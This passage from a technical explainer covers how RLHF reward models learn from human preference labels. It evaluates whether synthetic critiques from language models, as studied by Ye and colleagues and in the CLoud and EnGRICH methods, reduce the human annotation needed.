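# Synthetic critiques for training reward models: can generated feedback reduce the human annotation that RLHF needs?

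## What does a reward model learn from human labels, and what do the labels cost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula that scores every answer to an open question, while most people can read two answers and choose one. The method needs many such choices, and developers have to find, instruct and pay the people who make them. Since 2024, researchers have tried to get more out of each choice by attaching a synthetic critique, which is a short text from a language model about what is right and wrong with an answer. They hope that fewer human choices will be enough, and that the trained system will depend more on an answer's content than on its length or layout.

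### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF usually begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers to follow instructions. In the first stage, annotators read a prompt with two answers and record which one they prefer. This choice is the preference label, and the prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair. Developers then train a separate reward model on many of these pairs to give the preferred answer the higher score.

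In the second stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. No annotator takes part in this stage, so *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward model as a proxy for human assessment. Any mistake in the reward model becomes part of what the policy learns to aim for.

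Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes the procedure in unusual detail. Meta used two algorithms for the second stage. The first was rejection sampling, which draws several answers per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy on the kept answers. (Keeping the best of N answers without further training is called best-of-N.) Meta later added Proximal Policy Optimization, which draws one answer per prompt and updates the policy in small, limited steps.

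They also had to keep buying labels. As the policy improved, its answers became less like those in the existing preference pairs, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike the ones it trained on. The team therefore collected new comparisons of answers from the latest versions of the model, in weekly batches. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names the need for fresh answers and the cost and labour of collection as the two main difficulties with preference data.

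### From choices to scores

A reward model typically starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with people's choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Let *a* be the score of the answer that the annotator chose and *b* the score of the rejected answer. In the form that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) give in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is

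P = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

and the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −ln P.

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability P is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, the starting point for a model that has learned nothing.

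Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which widens the gap where the order is right and reverses it where the order is wrong. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap contributes little, since the loss at a gap of 3 is only 0.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the score as an absolute measurement.

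### What the label leaves out

A preference label records which answer the annotator chose, but not why. For example, suppose one answer to a question about the date of a treaty gives the right date in three tidy paragraphs, and the other gives a wrong date in a single line. The annotator chooses the long answer because its date is right. The loss on this pair falls if the reward model learns to score correct dates higher, but it falls just as readily if the model learns to score long or tidy answers higher. Only other pairs, such as those where the correct answer is shorter, can distinguish between these explanations, and a dataset may not have many of them.

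A superficial feature is a property such as length, format or tone that correlates with preference in the training data without making the answer better. A reward model can lower its loss by using even a weak correlation. For example, if the longer answer wins 60% of the time, a model that uses only length and gives the longer answer a probability of 0.6 reaches an average loss of 0.673, against 0.693 for guessing, and picks the preferred answer 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues count the difficulty of telling whether a reward model has fitted such features or the preferences themselves among the main problems with the standard approach. Annotators contribute to the problem because, as Lambert notes, their choices can be biased towards verbosity, certain formats and flattery of the user.

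The label is also relative, so when both answers are wrong, the annotator still marks the less wrong one as chosen. This doesn't harm the Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only the order of the two answers, but preference pairs alone don't show which answers were good.

### What annotators do, and how far they agree

Annotators do more than choose the better answer. For Llama 2, they wrote the prompt, chose between two answers and then rated the strength of their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from Nvidia (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picked one of six degrees of preference (or a seventh option for pairs in which neither answer was valid) and wrote their reasons. The scale had no middle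 option because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences.

For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had three to five people judge every pair of answers and justify their choice in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but could not consult a language model. For each pair, an annotator read on average about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, so a single label required roughly 18,000 to 30,000 characters of reading across the three to five people.

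The plain loss leaves out much of what annotators provide, including their reasons and how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work, as quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), dropped the weakest preferences and treated the remaining comparisons as "binary and of equal weight". The Llama 2 team used the strength ratings by subtracting a margin from the score gap, so that a strongly preferred answer must outscore the other by more. With a margin of 1, the pair in the example above would have a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength rating, which has the same effect as showing the model the clearer pairs more often. Models trained from the same base scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test, with this scaled loss and 91.5% with either the plain loss or the margin, a modest gain from information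 the annotators had already supplied.

People who judge the same pair often disagree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The raw HelpSteer2-Preference annotations reached 0.489 on a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing a further 22% of pairs, whose average judgement was a tie, raised it to 0.878. The high figure is partly a result of this procedure, which discards disagreement before measuring agreement. The procedure is also expensive, since an estimated 10,000 tasks, nearly all with at least three judgements, yielded 7,118 usable pairs.

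How often a reward model agrees with annotators depends heavily on how different the answers are. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", where chance would give 50%. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some widely used older test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree so often.

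Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for suspicious labels, on several public datasets. It flagged 3.58% of the samples in the original HelpSteer, 38.97% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, a Stanford collection drawn from online forums. No person checked the flagged samples. The highest figure is hard to accept because Llama 2's helpfulness model agreed with 80.0% of the labels in its SHP test set, which would be very unlikely if nearly half of them were random errors. The ranking of the datasets is more believable than the percentages, since HH-RLHF comes from an early period with weaker quality control.

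Annotators can also disagree without making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research in which they differed because the prompt was ambiguous or because they held different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices carry no signal because the annotator had no preference until someone asked for one. Extra judgements can average out carelessness, and a note on a factual error can help someone who overlooked it, but neither will settle a dispute between people who want different things from an answer.

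### How large the datasets are

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 and had about 1.5 million more available from public datasets. The reward models were still improving as data came in, so they could have learned more from additional labels.

Recent public datasets with purely human labels are far smaller. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs, and Lambert describes the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of its kind. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, some from the HelpSteer datasets and some that the developers generated with language models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators worked only on the first phase, which produced about a million pairs, many of them labelled by language models. Reward models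 and language models handled the rest without human supervision. Preference data has continued to grow, but mostly through machine labels. Large laboratories do not disclose what they buy, but Lambert's illustrative figure for a smaller contract with a data vendor is about $500,000.

### Critiques, and the models that write or read them

A critique is a short text that states what is right and wrong with an answer, or why one answer is better than another. People can write critiques, as the HelpSteer annotators did in brief. A synthetic critique is one written by a language model, called the critic. Researchers first used critiques to help human evaluators. According to Ye and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that critiques help annotators notice flaws they might otherwise have missed. Researchers later used critiques to train the reward model itself.

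A language model can supplement human labels or replace them. When it supplements them, a human still chooses between the answers, and the reward model reads each answer with a generated critique while training to predict the human choice. When it replaces them, the language model makes the choice itself, as GPT-4 did for the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model can learn to discount critiques that are a poor guide to the human choice, but it is trained to reproduce machine labels even when they are wrong. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of another chapter of Lambert's book, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while machine labels are consistent but more biased.

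Reward models come in two main kinds. A scalar reward model outputs a number, sometimes after reading or writing a critique. A generative reward model writes its assessment as text that includes its verdict, such as "Response 1 is better" or a mark out of ten. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, adds an intermediate class of "semi-scalar" models, which typically have one output layer for the critique and another for the score. These still produce a number outside the text, so they count as scalar reward models in the broad sense.

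### How researchers test a reward model

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy. They take pairs of answers where the better one is known and count how often the model scores it higher. Random scores would be right 50% of the time. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a correct pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 counts the same as one scored 1.2 and 1.19.

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024, became the standard collection of such pairs. Its main set has 2,985 pairs in four parts.

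| Part | Pairs | What the reward model has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct answer to an open-ended request and a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers to trick questions or subtly different instructions, where the worse answer often looks good on the surface |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer to a dangerous or offensive request; also a useful answer and a needless refusal when a harmless request merely sounds dangerous |
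| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and faulty solutions to mathematics problems (447 pairs) and programming tasks in six languages (984 pairs) |

The overall score is usually the average of the four parts, with mathematics and programming counting equally within Reasoning. The original version also included older preference test sets at half weight. The parts are small enough for chance to affect their scores. At 90% accuracy on Chat, sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead there is weak evidence that one model is better.

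By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues argued in their work on HelpSteer3-Preference that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between strong models. They also found that in part of the mathematics set, correct solutions mark their final result in one format and wrong solutions in another, so a reward model can choose correctly from the format alone. In some Chat Hard pairs, GPT-4 decided which answer was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

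RM-Bench covers similar ground (chat, safety, mathematics and code) and addresses some of these faults. For its chat questions, one strong model writes the correct answer, and the wrong answer is a copy with an inserted error, sometimes only one word long. Human checkers then confirm which answer is correct. The answers also vary in style and can be concise, long, or long with headings and lists. A pair is easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the wrong answer does, so the hard pairs test whether a reward model can identify the correct answer despite its plainer style.

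RewardBench 2, from June 2025, replaces pairwise comparison with a best-of-N task. The right answer has to outscore several alternatives, so random guessing succeeds less than 50% of the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus among its domains. The newer tests leave much more room for improvement. INF-ORM, an open 70-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues evaluated, scored 95.1% on RewardBench, 76.5% on RewardBench 2 and 75.4% on RM-Bench. Across 31 leading open models, they found that a rise from about 80% to above 90% on the original RewardBench did not reliably come with better results on newer tests.

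## Does a human label teach more when a critique is attached to it?

In the example of the treaty date, the human label fits "correct dates win" and "long answers win" equally well. A critique saying that the short answer's date is wrong would let the reward model connect the choice with something closer to the annotator's actual reason. Each label might then teach more, and developers might need fewer. Ye and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere and the University of Oxford, tested this idea in 2024 and published the final version of their study in April 2025. They concluded that one preference pair with good critiques can be as useful as about 40 pairs without critiques.

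The improvement is real but smaller than it looks from that figure. It also depends on a strong critic and a starting model with no earlier preference training.

### How the critique reaches the reward model

For each preference pair, the critic writes a short paragraph about each answer in a separate request. It receives the prompt and that answer, but not the competing answer or the annotator's label, so the critique can't simply reveal which answer the annotator preferred. The critic is instructed to be concise, specific and insightful, and to consider whether the answer does what the user asked and whether it is honest and factually correct.

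In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a card game to play at a birthday party. The first answer recommends Cards Against Humanity, and the second suggests a scavenger hunt or a limbo competition. The critique of the first answer says the game is popular and easy to play but may offend some guests. The critique of the second says the activities can be fun but that the user asked for a card game. Someone who read only the critiques could probably guess which answer an annotator would choose.

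The researchers append each critique to its answer, with a short note explaining what the added text is. The reward model reads the prompt, answer and critique as one input and outputs one score. Training uses the ranking loss with a margin *m*, as Meta did for Llama 2. If *a* and *b* are now the scores of the chosen and rejected answers with their critiques, then

loss = ln(1 + exp(*b* − *a* + *m*)).

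In the birthday example, the scores are 0.57 and 0.23, which give a loss of 0.54 with no margin and 0.78 with a margin of 0.5. The researchers don't report the margins they used. They train their baseline reward model with the same loss on the same human labels, but give it the answers without critiques.

This loss does not reward agreement with the critic, so the reward model can learn to discount misleading praise. But it can learn this only from the labels, and a small dataset may not be enough to correct for the critic's less obvious biases.

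Ye and colleagues suggest that critiques work like chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If one of two versions of a program has a bug, a reward model without critiques has to find the bug itself to score them correctly. With critiques, it may only have to learn that "this fails on an empty list" is a worse verdict than "this handles every case". A model could plausibly learn to compare such verdicts from a few thousand labels, but not to find bugs.

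The method also adds work after training, because a reward model trained on one critic's comments needs a comment from the same critic on every new answer it scores. The researchers therefore had each critic write 5,970 critiques for the 2,985 test pairs in RewardBench. During RLHF, the critic would have to comment on every answer the policy writes, which takes computation that plain reward models don't need.

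### The pairs, the critics and the starting models

The main experiments used 5,000 pairs of answers from conversations with a chatbot. A language model generated the opening prompts, and an earlier version of a model wrote both answers. One human annotator labelled each pair, marking the preferred answer as slightly better, better or significantly better, with no option to declare a tie.

Annotators chose "slightly better" for 86.6% of the pairs, "better" for 12.6% and "significantly better" for 0.8%, or about 40 pairs. The researchers' sample pair is two similar poems about the ocean, one marked slightly better. "Slightly better" labels are weak evidence about quality, as Llama 2's near-chance accuracy on its closest pairs suggests. Critiques may therefore have helped more here than they would with carefully checked labels.

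Six models from 2023 or early 2024 wrote the critiques: LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA2-70B-Chat from Meta, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct from Mistral, Command R and Command R+ from Cohere, and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI. Their comments on one answer, a list of uses for a paperclip, illustrate how they differed. LLaMA2-70B-Chat criticized the list in general terms for a lack of creativity. GPT-4 Turbo named uses that the list had missed, such as ejecting a SIM card or pressing a recessed reset button. Command R+ only praised the answer and called it a "helpful critique of the everyday item's potential", apparently confusing the answer with the critique it had been told to write.

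The reward models started from three saved language models, called checkpoints. LLaMA2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, and Command-35B, with 35 billion, were base models, trained only to predict text. Cohere had made the third, Command R, from Command-35B through further fine-tuning and training on a large amount of preference data. With six critics and one baseline for each checkpoint, the experiment compared 21 reward models.

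The researchers trained each model on the data once, in 155 steps of 32 pairs, because longer training led to overfitting. LLaMA2-7B was very sensitive to the training settings, so they chose its learning rate separately for each critic's data, using 195 additional pairs.

### The gains depend on the critic and the checkpoint

The table below gives the average accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, calculated from the published results with equal weight for each part.

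| Critic | LLaMA2-7B base | Command-35B base | Command R (preference-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Command R | 51.6% | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.9% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| Command R+ | 54.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

Critiques raised the average in 11 of 12 cases on the two base models. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added 8.3 percentage points for LLaMA2-7B and 11.5 for Command-35B, while Command R+'s added about 5 points for each. The smaller gains are less certain because sampling error on each average is about one point and the researchers report no repeated training runs. Command-35B's gains of 0.8 and 1.1 points with critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mixtral could be chance.

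The exception was LLaMA2-7B with critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, where the average fell by 2.7 points. Accuracy dropped from 60.0% to 38.8% on Safety and from 54.5% to 43.1% on Reasoning, but rose on Chat. Critiques from the same model did not harm Command-35B. A larger reward model may be better at discounting the flawed parts of a poor critique, but this experiment can't establish that because its two base models differ in origin as well as size.

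The results were very different for the preference-tuned checkpoint. Five of the six critics lowered its average by between 3.7 and 8.4 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 0.9 points is within sampling error. Command R+ had been the second-best critic for both base models but was the worst here, as accuracy on Reasoning fell from 90.3% to 72.8%. The researchers describe this as "limited improvement" and suggest that earlier preference training had left less to gain. That could explain a gain near zero, but not a loss. Command R may have already learned to judge answers without critiques, and 155 training steps with critiques may have weakened that ability without replacing it with anything as good.

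The same division appeared on PandaLM, a second test with 762 prompts and labels from three human evaluators. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy from 25.1% to 42.1% for LLaMA2-7B and from 36.8% to 50.7% for Command-35B. These gains are large, but both models started far below the 50% expected from random scores and ended near or below it. The preference-tuned checkpoint reached 63.4% without critiques, and adding critiques from any of the critics lowered its accuracy to between 51% and 55%.

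The gains stated in the paper's text are larger than those in its table. For GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, Ye and colleagues report an increase in the RewardBench average of 0.16 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.14 for Command-35B. In the table, the equal-weight averages rise by only 0.08 and 0.11, and weighting each part by its number of pairs gives about 0.12 for both. The equal weight of mathematics and programming within Reasoning doesn't explain the difference either, because accuracy on the mathematics pairs would have had to rise by more than 100 percentage points to bring LLaMA2-7B's gain up to 0.16. The published version repeats both figures from the 2024 preprint. The table's averages are safer to use because anyone can check them.

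### Does a better critique make a better reward model?

The researchers measured the quality of the critiques with Metacritique, a method that uses GPT-4's critiques as the reference. Precision reflects how much of a critique is factually right, and recall reflects how much of the reference critique it covers. The combined score, F1, was 0.55 for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which was also the weakest critic for both base models. The other four open critics scored between 0.62 and 0.64.

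These four are too close to rank against each other. Mixtral had the highest combined score but was fourth of the five for Command-35B. Command R+ had the highest precision, 0.77, and was the best of the five for both base models. This would fit the idea that false statements in a critique do more harm than omissions, but with five critics it is only a hint. The measure also favours critics that resemble GPT-4, so it can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo's own critiques were the best.

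Early in the project, Ye and colleagues also trained on a small number of critiques written by people. They report in an appendix that accuracy was slightly higher than with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, but they give no figures and don't state how many human critiques they used or which checkpoint they trained. The result makes it plausible that the benefit comes from the content of a critique and not from some peculiarity of machine text. It is reported in too little detail to show how close GPT-4 Turbo came to a human critic.

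### Could the critic have judged the answers itself?

Critiques might help only because the critic judges answers better than the reward model does. The reward model would then do little more than turn the critic's opinion into a number, and the human labels would matter less than they seem to. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each test answer from 0 to 10, either directly or after writing a critique. They counted a pair as correct if the preferred answer received the higher score.

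| System | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ gives marks | 54.6% | 27.7% | 67.1% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ writes a critique, then gives marks | 56.7% | 36.4% | 72.9% | 36.9% |
| Command-35B reward model with Command R+ critiques | 30.7% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 81.4% |

The reward model did far better on Reasoning and Chat Hard, and results also improved when Command R+ wrote a critique first. The researchers conclude from both findings that their method does more than pass on the critic's knowledge.

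The comparison is weakened by counting ties as wrong. Many of the errors on Reasoning were ties, in which Command R+ gave both answers the same mark. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would score 0% under this rule, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The 6.7% therefore mainly shows that an eleven-point scale is too coarse to separate two similar solutions. A reward model rarely produces ties, because its scores can differ by any small amount.

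Command R+ did much better when it could compare the answers directly. The 2024 preprint by Ye and colleagues included a result from the public RewardBench leaderboard in which Command R+ saw both answers and chose between them. It scored 95.1% on Chat, 57.6% on Chat Hard, 55.6% on Safety and 70.4% on Reasoning, averaging 69.7%. The Command-35B reward model that read Command R+'s critiques averaged 61.4% because it did poorly on Chat. It was ahead on the other three parts, so the human labels did add something that the critic lacked. But a developer interested in the overall score would have done better to ask Command R+ to choose. The published version of the paper omits this result.

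The researchers didn't run the control with GPT-4 Turbo, the critic behind the claim of 40 pairs. Its critiques produced the largest gains, but it is unknown how much of those gains GPT-4 Turbo could have produced by judging the answers itself.

### How many labels are the critiques worth?

Label equivalence is the number of plain preference pairs needed to match the accuracy that a smaller set reaches with critiques. To estimate it, Ye and colleagues trained Command-35B without critiques on sets of 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs and drew a curve through the results. They looked for where this curve reached the accuracy of each model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques.

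| Critic | Average with 5,000 pairs | Gain over no critiques | Matching number of plain pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 59.2% | 2.7 points | about 62,000 | 12.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 59.2% | 2.7 points | about 62,000 | 12.4 |
| Command R+ | 61.4% | 4.9 points | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.0% | 11.5 points | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The figure of 40 is 200,000 plain pairs divided by 5,000 pairs with critiques. It is a lower limit for GPT-4 Turbo, since the model trained without critiques had still not matched the accuracy of the model trained with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques at 200,000 pairs. The other critics achieved less than half that ratio. The paper's introduction equates 40 plain pairs with a single critique, while its conclusion correctly equates them with one pair and its critiques. Each pair has two critiques, so 5,000 pairs required 10,000 critiques,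 and each critique corresponds to about 20 plain pairs.

The ratios look large next to the gains because the plain curve is so flat. Suppose that accuracy rises by *s* points whenever the number of plain pairs doubles, and that critiques add *g* points. The plain set then has to double *g*/*s* times to catch up, which gives

ratio = 2^(*g*/*s*).

Going from 5,000 to 62,000 pairs is about 3.6 doublings. The plain model gained only 2.7 points over that range, or roughly 0.74 per doubling. At 3 points per doubling, the same critiques would have been worth 1.9 times as many labels instead of 12.4, and the 11.5 points from GPT-4 Turbo would have been worth about 14 times as many.

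Because the curve is so flat, even a negligible gain in accuracy translates into a large saving in labels. Critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the weakest critic in the study, raised Command-35B's average by 0.8 points, which is within sampling error. On a straight line between the averages at 5,000 and 62,000 pairs, that gain would make 5,000 pairs with critiques equivalent to about 23,000 plain pairs, a ratio of nearly five to one. Between the matches at 62,000 and 90,000 pairs, one point of accuracy corresponds to about 13,000 pairs. The ratios therefore have a wide margin of error, even before accounting for variation between training runs.

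Weighting the parts of RewardBench by their number of pairs raises the gain from Command R's critiques from 2.7 points to 4.1, which is still modest for a twelvefold reduction in human annotation.

### Why did more labels help so little?

A flat curve might mean that plain labels teach very little, which would support the case for critiques, but unclear labels or the training schedule could also explain it. Nearly seven in eight of the labels described in the paper record one person's slight preference, and a baseline with clearer labels might have improved faster. The 155 training steps that the researchers report cover one pass through 5,000 pairs, but a pass through 200,000 pairs at the same batch size takes 6,250 steps. They don't report how they adjusted the learning rate for these longer runs, and a poor choice would have made the baseline worse.

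The average may also hide large changes that cancel out. According to the paper, accuracy on Chat rose from below chance with 5,000 pairs to 91% with 10,000, though it isn't clear whether this refers to the model with critiques, the one without, or both. If the plain model improved this much, Chat alone would have raised its average by about 16 points, but that average was only 2.7 points higher at 62,000 pairs than at the start. The other three parts would have had to lose about 18 points each on average. Ye and colleagues report that accuracy on Chat Hard fell as the data grew. A label equivalence calculated from such an average would be a poor guide to any particular skill.

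The number of examples in that passage is also unclear, because the paper lists no dataset of 10,000 pairs. The graphs for individual parts have a mark for 10,000 on their axes, so the researchers may have trained an extra model without describing it. They also write that the models with and without critiques converge on Reasoning "with 20k training examples", but no dataset or graph has a point at 20,000. This is probably a slip for 200,000, where the overall averages also meet. The difference matters to anyone planning a dataset, because convergence at 20,000 pairs would mean that critiques stop helping on Reasoning at a size many developers can afford. The 2024 preprint contains the same two numbers, and the published version didn't correct or explain them.

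### Critiques on larger datasets

The researchers also added critiques from Command R+ to the three larger datasets. The model with critiques was clearly ahead of the one without at 5,000 and 50,000 pairs and still ahead at 100,000, but at 200,000 their averages were roughly equal. Critiques from this critic therefore reduced the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy but did not raise the accuracy reached with all the labels. Some advantage lasted longer on Reasoning and Chat Hard.

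Ye and colleagues argue that better critiques would keep their value on large datasets, citing GPT-4 Turbo as evidence. But they trained with its critiques on only 5,000 pairs and compared the result with the plain model at 200,000 pairs. That comparison shows that a strong critic can make up for a lack of labels, but they didn't test what the critic would add at 200,000 pairs.

The models trained on 200,000 pairs with and without Command R+'s critiques had similar averages, and the model trained on only 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat both. 
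Switching to a better critic therefore improved accuracy more than adding 195,000 human-labelled pairs. This result is easier to explain if much of the benefit comes from GPT-4 Turbo's comments on the test answers, which the plain model never receives, than if critiques mainly help the reward model learn from each label.

The researchers could have separated the two effects by training a reward model with critiques and testing it without them. If it still beat the baseline, the critiques would have improved what it learned from the labels. They used critiques in both training and testing or in neither, so their results apply to the critic and reward model together.

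The choice of starting checkpoint mattered as much as the best critic. Command R reached 69.5% when trained on the same 5,000 pairs without critiques, slightly more than Command-35B reached with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. By the researchers' conversion, starting from a preference-tuned model was also equivalent to adding more than 200,000 plain pairs. This saving relied on earlier preference data that Cohere had already paid for, but a developer with access to a tuned model can reuse that work. In this study, such a model gained almost nothing from critiques.

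All of these scores are also well below those of the best reward models of the time. Two leading models that the published version lists for October 2024 averaged about 94% on RewardBench. The label equivalence of 12 applies to the increase from 56.5% to 59.2%, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for a developer trying to get from 90% to 93%.

### Has anyone repeated the result with newer models?

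Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer critics and reward models. Critics have improved a great deal since GPT-4 Turbo, which could make their comments more valuable. But starting models have improved too, and the results for Command R suggest that critiques could help better models less. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

The closest recent work, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studies critiques written by people. It used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The other 48,000, from several public datasets, had only a preference label, made by people in some datasets and by automatic methods in others. *EnGRICH* trained generative reward models from Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, two newer language models already tuned to follow instructions.

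Their reward model doesn't receive critiques as input. It reads both answers, writes its own comparison and then names the better one. During training, a second system uses what it has learned from the human critiques to list the points that a sound comparison should cover. It then checks how many of these the reward model stated correctly (*m*), left out or covered only in part (*u*), or got wrong (*e*), and calculates

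*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

For example, a comparison that covers three points correctly, omits one and misstates one has a *q* of 6/9, or 0.67. The reward is zero for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a bonus proportional to *q* for a correct one, which favors well-supported verdicts over lucky ones. When every attempt at a pair is wrong, the reward model tries again with the list of points and the faults in one of its comparisons, but without the right answer.

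Li and colleagues report higher accuracy on all seven benchmarks, with both starting models. Their baselines include a reward model trained to give the correct verdict with no reward for the quality of its critique. The finished reward model judges new answers without the checking system, so help from a critic at that stage can't explain the gains, whereas it could explain those reported by Ye and colleagues. This is better evidence that critiques can improve what a reward model learns during training, and it comes from starting models that were already tuned.

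The result doesn't isolate the value of the human critiques, because a much stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted them into lists of points and labelled the examples that taught the second system to check comparisons. Some of the improvement may come from that model's judgement and some from the extra attempts at difficult pairs. The main comparison also measures accuracy on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show how many plain labels would have produced the same gain.

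## Can a reward model write its own critiques?

A reward model trained by Ye and colleagues' method still needs a separate critic after training. Two methods from 2024 instead use a single model that writes a critique of an answer and then outputs a score that takes the critique into account. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained such a model on critiques from a much larger language model and called the method CLoud. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used only critiques that their own model had written and called their method Critic-RM.

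Both methods beat plain reward models in their creators' tests. CLoud's results provide little evidence about whether critiques can reduce human annotation, because a language model supplied both its preference labels and its critiques. Critic-RM's training data included many human labels. When trained on a tenth of its pairs, Critic-RM beat a plain reward model trained on all of them, but it had no lead when safety questions were excluded.

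### CLoud: learning from a larger model's critiques

Unlike a plain reward model, CLoud keeps the layer that predicts the next word alongside the scoring layer. The model reads a prompt and one answer, then writes a critique. The scoring layer uses the prompt, answer and critique to produce a score.

Ankner and colleagues begin with preference pairs in which every answer has a critique from a larger model. They fine-tune a smaller model to reproduce these critiques. The smaller model then writes a new critique of every answer in the training set, and the researchers discard the larger model's versions. Finally they add the scoring layer and train the whole model on its own critiques with

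loss = −ln P + λ*C*.

*P* is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. It is calculated from the two scores as in a plain reward model, except that each score now depends on a critique as well as an answer. *C* is the critique loss, the sum of −ln of the probability the model assigned to each word in the two critiques.

The first term trains the model to score the preferred answer above the other one. The second keeps the model able to write critiques. Both terms alter the same network, so training on the scores alone could damage the critiques on which the scores depend. Ankner and colleagues also wanted the second term to limit overfitting. They tried values of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 for λ, which sets the balance between the two terms. The 8-billion-parameter model did best with 1.25 and the 70-billion-parameter model with 0.75.

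Both models started from Llama 3 base models. On RewardBench, CLoud's average accuracy was 4.65 percentage points above a plain reward model's at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points above it at 70 billion. It was ahead in all four parts of the benchmark at both sizes. On Chat and Safety, the small CLoud model even beat the large plain one. (CLoud also chose better answers in best-of-N, by a smaller margin.)

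No person labelled any of the training pairs. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, Meta's largest model at the time, chose the better answer in each pair and then wrote the critiques. The plain reward model therefore learned from one verdict per pair, while CLoud learned from the same verdict and two detailed critiques. Some of CLoud's lead may come from this extra information from a stronger model. The researchers also didn't vary the number of pairs, so their results can't show how many human labels the method would save.

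### Why the model trains on its own critiques

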